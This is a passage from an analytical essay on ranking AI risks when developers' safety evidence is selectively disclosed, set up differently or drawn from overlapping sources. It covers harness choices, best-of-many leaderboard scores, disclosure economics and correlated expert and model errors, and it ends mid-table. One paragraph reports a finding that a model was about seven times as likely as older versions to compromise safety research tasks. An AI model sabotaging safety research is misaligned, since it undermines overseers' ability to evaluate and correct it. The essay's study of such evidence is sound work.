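The widest gaps in reporting come from developers' choice of which systems to cover. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Of the 13 agents identified as having "frontier levels" of autonomy, only four had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. A developer may have tested the model inside the agent, but a model that can also browse the web and run code may behave differently. The timing of tests also matters. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers had finished their work only after a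 period of broad use inside the company, so their results came too late to inform anyone about the risk during that period.

Developers also differ in which tests they run. The institute's reviewers noted that xAI published no data on whether its model could do AI research, and that Meta left out tests of manipulation. A human uplift trial measures how much further people get with a dangerous task when they have an AI system's help. The reviewers concluded that no company had run one on its flagship model, although the evidence they received for Google mentions preliminary results from a trial by an outside laboratory. Some gaps may just reflect different priorities. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack, while Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 also covers interpretability and the model's welfare.

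Developers mainly publish results in system cards, which are technical reports on new systems. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data and inflate the scores, but it still disclosed more than the other two companies. A reader who looked only at what Anthropic had stopped disclosing would therefore mark down the company that disclosed the most about contamination.

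A card can also contain a bad result without drawing attention to it. According to Simula, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but the card puts this finding beneath a reassuring headline. An analyst who copies only the summary will miss it. The ratio is also hard to use without the underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold.

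### One system, two scores

Developers can publish every result and still choose which figure to put in the headline. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the effect of that choice can be. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the system has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses (the software that passes the task to the model and manages its memory). The Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations.

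| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the 99.9%, which is the best result from six settings. The choice of setting hardly matters on the Provider Adapter, where the average is 98.3%, but on the Standard harness the best setting is 18 points above the average.

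The harness matters most when people compare systems. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's score was therefore about eight times Sol's on the same harness, but the mixed comparison made it look like about thirteen times. OpenAI already knew how much the set-up mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about Sol's results with the same two kinds of feature turned on.

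The Standard figure is better for ranking systems against each other, because every system faces the same conditions. But the higher figure is more useful for judging what a capable criminal could do with Astra, since the criminal would presumably use the best set-up available. ARC Prize now plans to report both. A statistical model can also use both, as long as it treats the two harnesses as separate sources with their own scales.

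Scores can also be hard to compare when they follow different scoring rules. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can operate a computer. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra with partial credit for unfinished tasks, while another model's published score of 20.6% counts only tasks completed in full. A system that did 73% of the work on every task and finished none would score 73% by the first rule and 0% by the second. Astra's full-completion score could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 72.6%, and the other model's partial-credit score anywhere from 20.6% to nearly 100%, so the two published scores can't be used to rank the systems.

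Evaluators must also choose how to score refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a test question, evaluators could either record a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Suppose Fable 5 solves 60% of the tasks it attempts and Opus 4.8 solves half of the flagged ones. The score is 55% if flagged tasks count as failures, 59% if Opus 4.8's answers count and 60% if the evaluator drops those tasks. A risk ranking that counts flagged tasks as failures would treat a safeguard as a lack of ability, which would be a mistake if a user could get around the safeguard.

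### Private testing and the best of many tries

A developer that tests several versions of a system and publishes only the highest score tends to overstate the system's ability, even if every test is fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. It found that some companies could test many private variants at once without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten active variants in early 2025, and the academic laboratories had none.

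The size of the bias follows from the statistics of random draws. If n variants are equally good and their measured scores follow a normal distribution, the highest score will exceed the true value, on average, by the following number of standard errors:

| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the highest score | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Going from one variant to ten adds 1.54 standard errors, and going from ten to 27 adds less than 0.5.

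Singh and colleagues checked this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, because if the margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its best score. With that standard error, the best of ten identical variants would score about 16 points too high, and the best of 27 about 21.

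Variants usually differ in quality as well, so part of the gain from picking the best is real. In a second experiment, two versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097. Suppose the true quality of a company's variants has a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the noise. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(11² + 11²) = 15.6 points, and the best of ten will score about 24 points above the average. Half of this is real improvement and half is luck, so the published score is about 12 points too high.

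Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Since more variants can't reduce the expected gain, at least one of these figures must be wrong or rest on different assumptions. The team acknowledges that several of its members work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Neither point affects the argument that choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result.

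Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, updated its rules in April 2026. A developer must confirm in writing that a model scored before release is identical to the one it will release. This prevents a company from earning a score with one version and selling another. But the company can still test several variants and release the one with the luckiest score, and readers can't correct for this unless they know how many it tried.

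Selective reporting can bias a risk ranking in either direction, depending on the test. Picking the highest score on a hacking test makes a system look more dangerous, while picking the best score on a refusal test makes it look safer. Taking the highest of several results is a reasonable precaution when checking whether a system could be dangerous, since a single attempt may not reveal its full ability. But it is a poor way to compare two developers if one made ten attempts and the other made one.

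### When does silence mean bad news?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) separately argued that a seller who says nothing about quality must have something to hide. Suppose the risks of many AI systems are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own system's level. If every developer stays silent, readers will assume that each system is at the average of 50, so developers below 50 can improve their reputations by publishing. Once they have, the remaining systems average 75, so developers between 50 and 75 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the developers of the riskiest systems stay silent, and readers can assume the worst about any developer that does.

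The argument needs at least four premises, and AI developers fit none of them well.

**Readers know that a result exists.** The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets record "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and Mistral's tests of biological and chemical risk. These companies may have run no tests or withheld the results. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this doubt lets some developers hide bad news. In the example above, suppose 75% of developers have tested their systems and readers can't tell which ones. Developers then publish only results below 67. Half of the silent developers have no result and an average risk of 50, and the other half are hiding results that average 83. Together they average 67, so a developer with a result of 70 does better by staying silent.

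**Publishing has drawbacks for developers.** A bad result could become evidence in court, and the institute notes that wrongful-death suits against AI companies have multiplied. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed test transcripts might reveal hazardous information, though companies could redact parts that aren't central to the result. Running and writing up tests also takes staff, which is a bigger burden for a small company. If these drawbacks are as bad for a developer as looking 10 points riskier, every developer with a risk score above 80 will stay silent, and the silent systems will average 90 instead of 100.

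The argument assumes that readers can verify what a developer publishes, which is not always possible. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because the results depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It says this is common across the industry. When readers can't check a result, a developer with bad news can publish a flattering figure rather than stay silent, so a good report is weaker evidence of safety than the argument assumes.

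Developers may not always want to look low-risk on a hacking or biology test, because a high score suggests danger but also makes the system look powerful. A company with a weak system might withhold an embarrassing score, and in that case its silence would suggest lower risk.

China requires some developers to file security assessments with regulators, and the institute suggests that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments. A company that reports nothing publicly can therefore still be reporting a good deal to its government.

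Silence may still carry some information when these premises fail, but analysts need to work out how much.

### How far silence should move an estimate

If an analyst assumes how often developers of low-risk and high-risk systems publish, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system without a published result is high-risk. Suppose 30% of systems are high-risk, and developers publish a test result for 80% of low-risk systems but only 40% of high-risk ones. Out of 100 systems, those without a published result would include 0.6 × 30 = 18 high-risk systems and 0.2 × 70 = 14 low-risk ones. The probability that one of them is high-risk is therefore 18/32, or 56%. If developers instead published results for 70% of high-risk systems, only nine high-risk systems would lack a published result, and the probability would be 9/23, or 39%.

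The same calculation shows why the average of the published results is misleading. In the first case, developers publish results for 12 high-risk and 56 low-risk systems, so high-risk systems make up only 18% of the published results but 30% of all systems.

What matters is how much more common silence is among high-risk systems. The odds of high risk start at 30 to 70, and silence multiplies them by

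(1 − h) / (1 − l)

where h and l are the probabilities that a developer publishes when the risk is high and when it is low. The multiplier is 3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If developers rarely publish a test whatever the result, silence is almost meaningless. With publication rates of 10% for low-risk and 5% for high-risk systems, it raises the probability only from 30% to 31%. Human uplift trials are in roughly this position, since hardly any company publishes one.

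Nobody knows these probabilities for AI developers, so an analyst should state a range for each and show the result for each combination of values. The table does this for a prior of 30%.

| Published if low-risk | 20% published if high-risk | 40% published if high-risk | 70% published if high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 34% | 20% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% | 39% |
| 90% | 77% | 72% | 56% |

The top right cell covers the case where developers of riskier systems publish more often, so not publishing suggests lower risk. This is plausible because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the most safety evidence and also make some of the most capable systems. A range that left this case out would build in the suspicion that developers who don't publish have riskier systems.

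Working backwards from a decision is often easier. If a regulator inspects any system that is more likely than not to be high-risk, silence triggers an inspection only when the multiplier is above 70/30, or about 2.33. Experts can then debate whether silence is more than 2.33 times as common among developers of high-risk systems as among other developers, instead of agreeing on two probabilities.

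The same reasoning applies to a ranking. In the six-hazard example, F ranks above A exactly when its missing index is above 55. Suppose the analyst initially puts the chance of this at 50%, then learns that the laboratory tested F but kept the result private. The chance that F ranks above A rises to 60% with a multiplier of 1.5 and to 75% with a multiplier of 3.

Results withheld by the same developer should not always count as separate evidence. If a company withholds three results and each one multiplies the odds of high risk by 1.5, treating them as independent raises the probability of high risk from 30% to 59%. But if the company has a policy of publishing nothing, the three withheld results reflect one decision, so the multiplier should be applied once, which raises the probability to 39%.

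Publication rates also change. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that AI companies are withholding key information, but new state laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. As more companies publish, an analyst should move down the table, because silence becomes more unusual and more suspicious. However, developers can still choose which tests to run and which set-up to quote in a summary.

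### Can a model estimate the selection?

An analyst might hope to estimate the selection from the data instead of assuming it. The best-known method comes from James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). It uses two equations, one for the result and one for the decision to publish, and allows their errors to be correlated. If results have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the average published result is

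μ + ρσ × φ(c)/Φ(c)

Here ρ is the correlation between the result and the tendency to publish, Φ(c) is the share of results that developers publish, and φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c. When developers publish half of their results, c is 0 and the ratio φ(c)/Φ(c) is 0.80.

Suppose risk scores have a standard deviation of 20 and ρ is −0.5, so developers are less likely to publish high scores. The published scores then average 0.5 × 20 × 0.80 = 8 points below the true average. If the published scores average 50, the true average is 58 and the unpublished scores average 66. With ρ at −0.9, the published scores would average 14 points too low.

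ρ is hard to estimate because analysts can't see the unpublished results. The most convincing approach uses something that affects whether developers publish but not the risk itself. A reporting law might qualify. If published scores get worse as soon as the law takes effect, developers were probably hiding bad results before. But the law might also lead developers to make their systems safer or test them more thoroughly, and then the change in scores would reflect those effects as well as the change in reporting.

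Without such a variable, the model has to rely on the exact shape of the normal curve. The ratio φ(c)/Φ(c) falls almost linearly from 1.53 at c = −1 to 0.29 at c = 1, so if company size affects both risk and publication, the model can barely distinguish the effect of size from the effect of hiding results. It would also be estimating three numbers (an average, a size effect and a selection effect) from five published results.

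Medical researchers use related models to detect publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to favour studies with striking results. One approach is to look for a sudden drop in the number of results just short of a cut-off, such as statistical significance. If 30 published results fall just above the cut-off and ten just below it, results below it were probably published about a third as often. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 450 times. But with three results above and one below, the same ratio is little evidence of publication bias, because four coin tosses split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time.

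Frontier AI has far too few comparable results for these methods. A handful of companies each publish one score per system, often using different test set-ups, and the cut-off a developer worries about may be private. A fitted selection model would give a correction that looked precise but depended almost entirely on the model's assumptions. The table of publication rates also depends on assumptions, but the reader can see what they are.

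### How the Future of Life Institute graded the gaps

In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, experts graded companies on incomplete evidence. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers read the public evidence and the answers to a 35-question survey, and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.3 for A+ and 0 for F, and averaged them.

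Five companies answered the survey, and the four that didn't (Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek) took the bottom four places. If non-response had nothing to do with the grades, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of this happening. But the pattern doesn't show that these companies were hiding bad practices, because answering the survey gave reviewers more evidence to credit, and companies that ignore surveys may also publish little elsewhere.

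Not answering the survey also lowered grades directly, because taking part was one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers had weighted those indicators equally, full marks rather than none on this one would add about 0.4 points in that domain and 0.07 overall. That is too small to explain why xAI scored 0.65 and Meta 1.32, but more than enough to decide the order of Z.ai, which answered and scored 0.88, and Alibaba, which did not and scored 0.87.

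The institute's account of its grading includes no rule for missing evidence. Reviewers saw the gaps and chose their own weights, so each could decide what a gap meant. They differed on whistleblowing, where some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. In risk assessment, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F because they offered little or nothing to assess.

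The alternative is to treat those four grades as unknown. In the table, each F counts as zero, but the true grade can be anything from 0 to 4.3, which could raise a company's overall score by up to 4.3/6 = 0.72.

| Company | Published score | Score if risk assessment is unknown | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.32 | 4–6 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.88–1.60 | 4–8 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 0.87–1.59 | 4–8 |
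| xAI | 0.65 | 0.65 | 7–9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.47–1.19 | 5–9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.33–1.05 | 5–9 |

Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) keep the top three places whatever the missing grades are. The order of the other six depends heavily on how the index treats non-reporting in a single domain.

Counting missing results as zero gives companies a reason to publish their results. Suppose a company would score 3.0, 3.0 and 0.5 on three tests, an average of 2.17. If the index ignores missing results, the company can raise its average to 3.0 by hiding the worst one, but if missing results count as zero, hiding it lowers the average to 2.0. This is a strong argument for counting them as zero in an index meant to hold companies to account.

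Grading companies on what they publish is a poor way to measure risk, because a company that tests carefully and publishes nothing gets the same grade as one that never tests. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek's silence may also matter less than the same silence from a leading developer, because DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade.

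A risk ranking should therefore treat a withheld result as unknown, show the resulting range, and grade disclosure separately. This need not reward secrecy, because a regulator choosing whom to inspect can use the unfavourable end of each range. A company that publishes nothing would then go to the front of the inspection queue, and could leave it by releasing its results.

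## How much does another source add when sources overlap?

The latent-variable model weighted the sources as if their errors were independent. But sources often share experts, data or tests, so their errors tend to be in the same direction. An overlapping source can still add information, but less than it seems to, and sometimes almost none.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose n sources measure the same hazard. Each has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ. An analyst can split each error into a part that all the sources share, with variance ρσ², and a separate part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the variance of the separate part by n but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the variance of the average is

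σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m independent sources would have a variance of σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number of sources. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the sources' errors, however many sources there are.

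| Sources | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 272 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| no limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler add that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and an eleventh of the same kind adds the equivalent of only 0.015 more. An independent source of the same quality would add 1, so it's usually better to look for a different kind of evidence than to add experts to a panel.

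The bottom rows illustrate the possible effect on the survey of 272 AI experts, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between their errors. Nobody has measured the actual correlation. At 0.2, the 34 experts who rated environmental harm would provide as much information as 4.5 independent experts, and the 163 who rated lack of transparency would provide as much as 4.9.

Shared errors also make confidence intervals too narrow, because the usual interval reflects only how much the experts differ. To include shared errors, an analyst would multiply the interval's width by √(1 + nρ/(1 − ρ)). The survey's 120 raters put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, with an interval of 16.9–26.4%. A correlation of just 0.05 between the raters' errors would make the interval 2.7 times as wide, or roughly 9–34%.

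Shared errors damage a ranking only when they affect some hazards more than others, as a misleading report about one of them would.

### When the experts have seen the index

A panel's errors can become correlated with an index if the experts look at the index before giving their ratings. Suppose the panel and the index both have an error variance of 1, and the true levels of risk follow a standard normal distribution, as in the latent-variable model. The standard deviation of the estimate is then

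- 1/√(1 + 1) = 0.71 with the index alone
- 1/√(1 + 2) = 0.58 with both, if their errors are independent
- 1/√(1 + 1.11) = 0.69 with both, if their errors have a correlation of 0.8

In the last case, the effective number of sources is 2/1.8 = 1.11, so the panel hardly reduces the uncertainty at all.

An analyst who wrongly treats the index and the panel as independent gives each a weight of 1/3 and reports a standard deviation of 0.58. The true figure is 0.715, slightly worse than the 0.707 from the index alone, because the analyst no longer pulls the estimate far enough towards the average.

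Experts' errors are also correlated when they learn from the same material, the case studied in *Combining Overlapping Information*. Suppose two experts each average four equally reliable test results, and three of the four are the same. Their errors have a correlation of 3/4, the share of results they have in common. The experts saw five different results between them, but the average of their two estimates is only as precise as about 4.6 separate results, because it gives each shared result twice the weight of the others. Averaging the five results directly would recover the lost precision.

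### Weights that turn negative

If an analyst knows the correlation, the best weights can take it into account. For two sources with error standard deviations s and t, and ignoring the pull towards the average, these weights are proportional to

t² − ρst for the source with error s, and s² − ρst for the source with error t

If two sources have error standard deviations s and t, with t the larger, the source with error t gets a negative weight once the correlation ρ between their errors exceeds s/t. Suppose the index has an error standard deviation of 1, the panel has 2, and the correlation is 0.6. The weights are then proportional to 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 for the index and 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 for the panel. Scaled to sum to 1, they are 1.08 and −0.08.

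A combined estimate can reasonably be lower than both the index and the panel's reading when the panel repeats the index's errors in a larger form. If the panel's reading is then higher than the index, both are probably too high. For example, when the index is 1.0 and the panel's reading is 2.0, the combined estimate is 0.92.

Practitioners avoid negative weights partly because they are hard to defend. Few decision-makers would accept that a hazard moved down the list because the experts thought it was worse. The benefit is also small. In this example, the negative weight lowers the error variance by 1.5% compared with using the index alone, but the same weights raise it by 5% if the true correlation is 0.4 instead of 0.6. Setting the panel's weight to zero avoids that risk and gives up only the 1.5% reduction.

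### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

Correcting the weights requires an estimate of the error correlation, but the sources' own readings don't provide one. Kaufmann and Kraay give the extreme case in which one source analyses every country and another copies it. The two agree perfectly, but the copy adds no information. Since nobody can observe the true level or the errors, an analyst can't tell how much of the agreement between sources comes from the true level and how much from shared errors.

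For example, a correlation of 0.75 between two sources has at least these two explanations:

| Explanation | Error variance of each source | Correlation of errors | Standard deviation of combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate and independent | 0.33 | 0 | 0.38 |
| less accurate, with shared errors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

A model that assumes independent errors always uses the top row, so its precision weights are higher for sources that copy each other. Suppose two panels and an index each have an error variance of 1. The panels share most of their members, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while the index's errors are independent of both. The panels' readings then have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with the index.

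The three-source formula for reliability gives 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9 for each panel and 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.28 for the index, although the true reliability of all three is 0.5. The model therefore gives the two panels 98% of the weight, when the best share is 53%. The standard error calculated from the model is 0.23, but the true value is 0.88. Using any one of the three sources alone would have given a lower true standard error of 0.71.

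Equal weights limit this damage, but they still give the two panels two thirds of the total. Sources that copy each other can influence both the weighted and equal-weight versions of the governance indicators, so the close match between the two versions is only partly reassuring.

### The World Bank's test for shared errors

Kaufmann and Kraay looked for indirect evidence of shared errors in the Worldwide Governance Indicators. They compared country ratings by experts at four commercial firms (the Economist Intelligence Unit, Crisis24, Political Risk Services and S&P Global) with two surveys of company managers. All six sources cover governance from a business point of view.

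The test assumes that commercial experts are more likely to copy each other than to share errors with the managers. If the commercial ratings correlate more strongly with each other than with the surveys, shared errors may be the reason. If the firms also adjust their ratings each year to match their competitors', the correlations between their ratings should rise over time.

Kaufmann and Kraay calculated these correlations for each of the six dimensions and every year since 2005. On five dimensions, the commercial ratings were no more correlated with each other than with the surveys. On all six, the correlations among the commercial ratings stayed flat or fell slightly over time. Kaufmann and Kraay conclude that shared errors may not matter much for their method, but call the evidence "suggestive, not conclusive", because sources can correlate through either accuracy or shared error.

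The test could miss a moderate amount of copying if the surveys are more accurate than the experts. Suppose the commercial ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and an error correlation of 0.2, while the surveys have a reliability of 0.72 and independent errors. The ratings then correlate at (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 with each other and at √(0.5 × 0.72) = 0.6 with the surveys, so the test doesn't detect the copying. It would also miss errors that experts and managers share, for instance if both assume that a country with a booming economy must be well governed.

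The World Bank also reduces overlap before fitting the model. It excludes Transparency International's corruption index, which compiles other sources, and has dropped parts of the Heritage Foundation's index that came to rely on existing data. If a source asks several questions about the same dimension, the World Bank averages the answers and counts the result once, since the same analyst may have given them all.

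Kaufmann and Kraay refuse to combine the six dimensions into one overall index because they think it would be too broad to interpret and because many sources contribute to more than one dimension. A firm that rates a country too generously on corruption may do the same on the rule of law. If each dimension had a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of their average would be 0.12 if the errors were independent and 0.23 if they had a correlation of 0.5. Nobody can calculate the margin of error without knowing the correlation. The 2025 revision of the indicators keeps the dimensions separate for the same reasons.

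A single score for total AI risk would have this problem too. If the same experts rate cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation, their errors are probably correlated across all three, so adding the ratings would not cancel the errors out.

### Overlap in the evidence on AI

Few outsiders can test a frontier system before its release, so experts on different panels probably rely on many of the same system cards and news reports. An error in one of these can mislead all of them. For example, some news stories compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses, and any expert who relied on those stories would overestimate GPT-6 Astra's improvement. Asking more experts who read the same stories would not correct the error.

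Recruitment can increase the overlap. Saeri et al. found some experts by asking participants to nominate colleagues, and others through professional networks and a database of conference attendees and authors. These are practical ways to reach specialists, but colleagues tend to read the same work and may share views about which risks matter. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

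The survey's Delphi design also links the experts' answers to each other, since experts saw the group's answers and reasons before revising their own. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each then moves halfway towards the average of 30%. They now say 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The average hasn't changed, but an interval based on their spread would be half as wide.

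The revision can also improve the average if experts correct a misunderstanding or learn from each other's reasons. An analyst should keep the answers from every round, because the final round may give the best estimate, but the first better shows how much the experts disagreed before they influenced each other.

Indices overlap when they include the same tests. For example, FORTRESS is one of the five evaluations in the Artificial Analysis safety index. Suppose the five count equally and have independent errors of the same size. Averaging the index with a separate FORTRESS score would give FORTRESS 60% of the total weight and each of the other tests 10%. The best weight for the separate score is zero, because the index already contains all of its information.

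A developer's assessments of its own model overlap in a similar way. A capability level, a system card and a table of benchmark scores may all depend on the same internal tests. If those tests failed to bring out the model's full ability, all three would understate it. A test by an outside laboratory adds more, as long as the laboratory designs it separately and doesn't rely on the developer's software.

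Some researchers now use language models in place of experts, which can create the strongest overlap. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried this alongside human panels. They gave one language model five expert profiles, such as a specialist in simulated attacks, and averaged the estimates. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, which is only a guess, five profiles would be worth 1.19 independent experts and fifty would be worth 1.24.

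Murray and colleagues found that the simulated estimates closely followed those of one human group but not a second, which is useful but limited evidence that the estimates are accurate. The estimates also changed little when the evidence came from a different benchmark of similar skills. This consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model with a fixed misconception would also give consistent answers.

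### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using several language models instead of one should reduce the overlap, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
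| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

This measure excludes questions that either model answered correctly, so two models don't look similar just because both are accurate. Some high figures, such as the 97% for two related models from Meta, have an obvious cause. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

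Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models. On HELM, the fitted agreement rate is 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 74% for two models one standard deviation above average. A panel of the best models from several companies may therefore be less independent than it looks. The study predates the current generation of models, so we can't tell from it whether the pattern has continued as models improved.

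These agreement rates can't replace ρ in the formula for the effective number of sources, but another part of the study gives a closer substitute. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 jobs, and the researchers measured how far each rating differed from a human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. At that value, an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.5 independent ones. The true limit is probably higher, because a mistake in the human rating shifts every model's difference at once, which raises the correlation.

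Shared errors also affect tests in which one model marks another's answers. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, the other model gets 70 right, and both are right on 65. They are then both wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong answer on nine of these, the judge marks those nine as correct and the model scores 65 + 9 = 74. If they had agreed only by chance, on five of the 15, the model would have scored 70, its true score. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

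Giving one model different instructions may not help much either. Kim and colleagues cite research on writing code in which changing the prompt or increasing the randomness of a model's output did not fix its lack of variety. Murray and colleagues used both methods to vary their simulated experts. Estimating risks differs from writing code, so someone would need to measure whether the simulated experts make separate errors.

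More recently, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to model disagreement among judges in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*. In one example, three judges compare three answers to a coding task. One answer is correct but terse, another is polished but has a fatal bug, and the third is incomplete. A coding expert has a 62% chance of preferring the correct answer to the polished one, while two general judges each have a 15% chance. Pooling their votes gives the correct answer a 31% chance of beating the polished one, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

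Their method treats each judge's score for an item as the consensus score, multiplied by how strongly that judge follows the consensus, plus a pattern of disagreement specific to that judge. This reveals the coding expert's different view, but the consensus still favours the answer with the bug. The method is useful for spotting a minority who may know something, but it can't detect an error that every judge makes. If all three had missed the bug, there would have been no disagreement to find.

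### Reducing and allowing for overlap

The simplest way to find overlap is to make a source map, which lists the people, data, tests and models behind each source. Even a short map can show where an analyst would count the same evidence twice.

| Sources | What they have in common | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk survey and *International AI Safety Report 2026* | at least six authors, much of the same literature | treat the report as background to the survey, not as a second vote |
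| Artificial Analysis safety index and FORTRESS | FORTRESS | use one or the other |
| A developer's capability level and system card | the same internal tests | count them as one source |
| Simulated experts run on one language model | the model | average them and count them as one source |

Merging two sources loses some information unless one is an exact copy of the other. Two equally precise sources with an error correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.11 independent sources, so counting them as one loses very little. If the correlation is 0.3, they are equivalent to 1.54 independent sources, and it's better to keep both and adjust their weights.

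Preventing overlap is easier than correcting it afterwards. A panel can rate the hazards before seeing the index, just as the experts in Murray and colleagues' human panels estimate alone before they discuss. Experts who haven't seen the index know less, so their ratings may be less accurate. But in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8, the panel added only 0.11 to the precision. A panel with independent errors would add at least that much with an error standard deviation up to three times as large. The experts can still see the index later and explain any changes, as long as the analyst keeps their original ratings.

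When overlap can't be prevented, an analyst has to estimate the correlation or try several values. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that people's direct estimates of correlations varied less than estimates derived from other questions, and that averaging several methods can help. Their subjects judged correlations between quantities, and it may be harder to judge how far experts' mistakes overlap. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* warns that the combined result is quite sensitive to dependence, which is a good reason to show results for more than one correlation value.

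The table does this for the six hazards, using the readings from the latent-variable model. The panel has a precision of 2 and the index a precision of 1, and each column assumes a different correlation between their errors.

| Hazard | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
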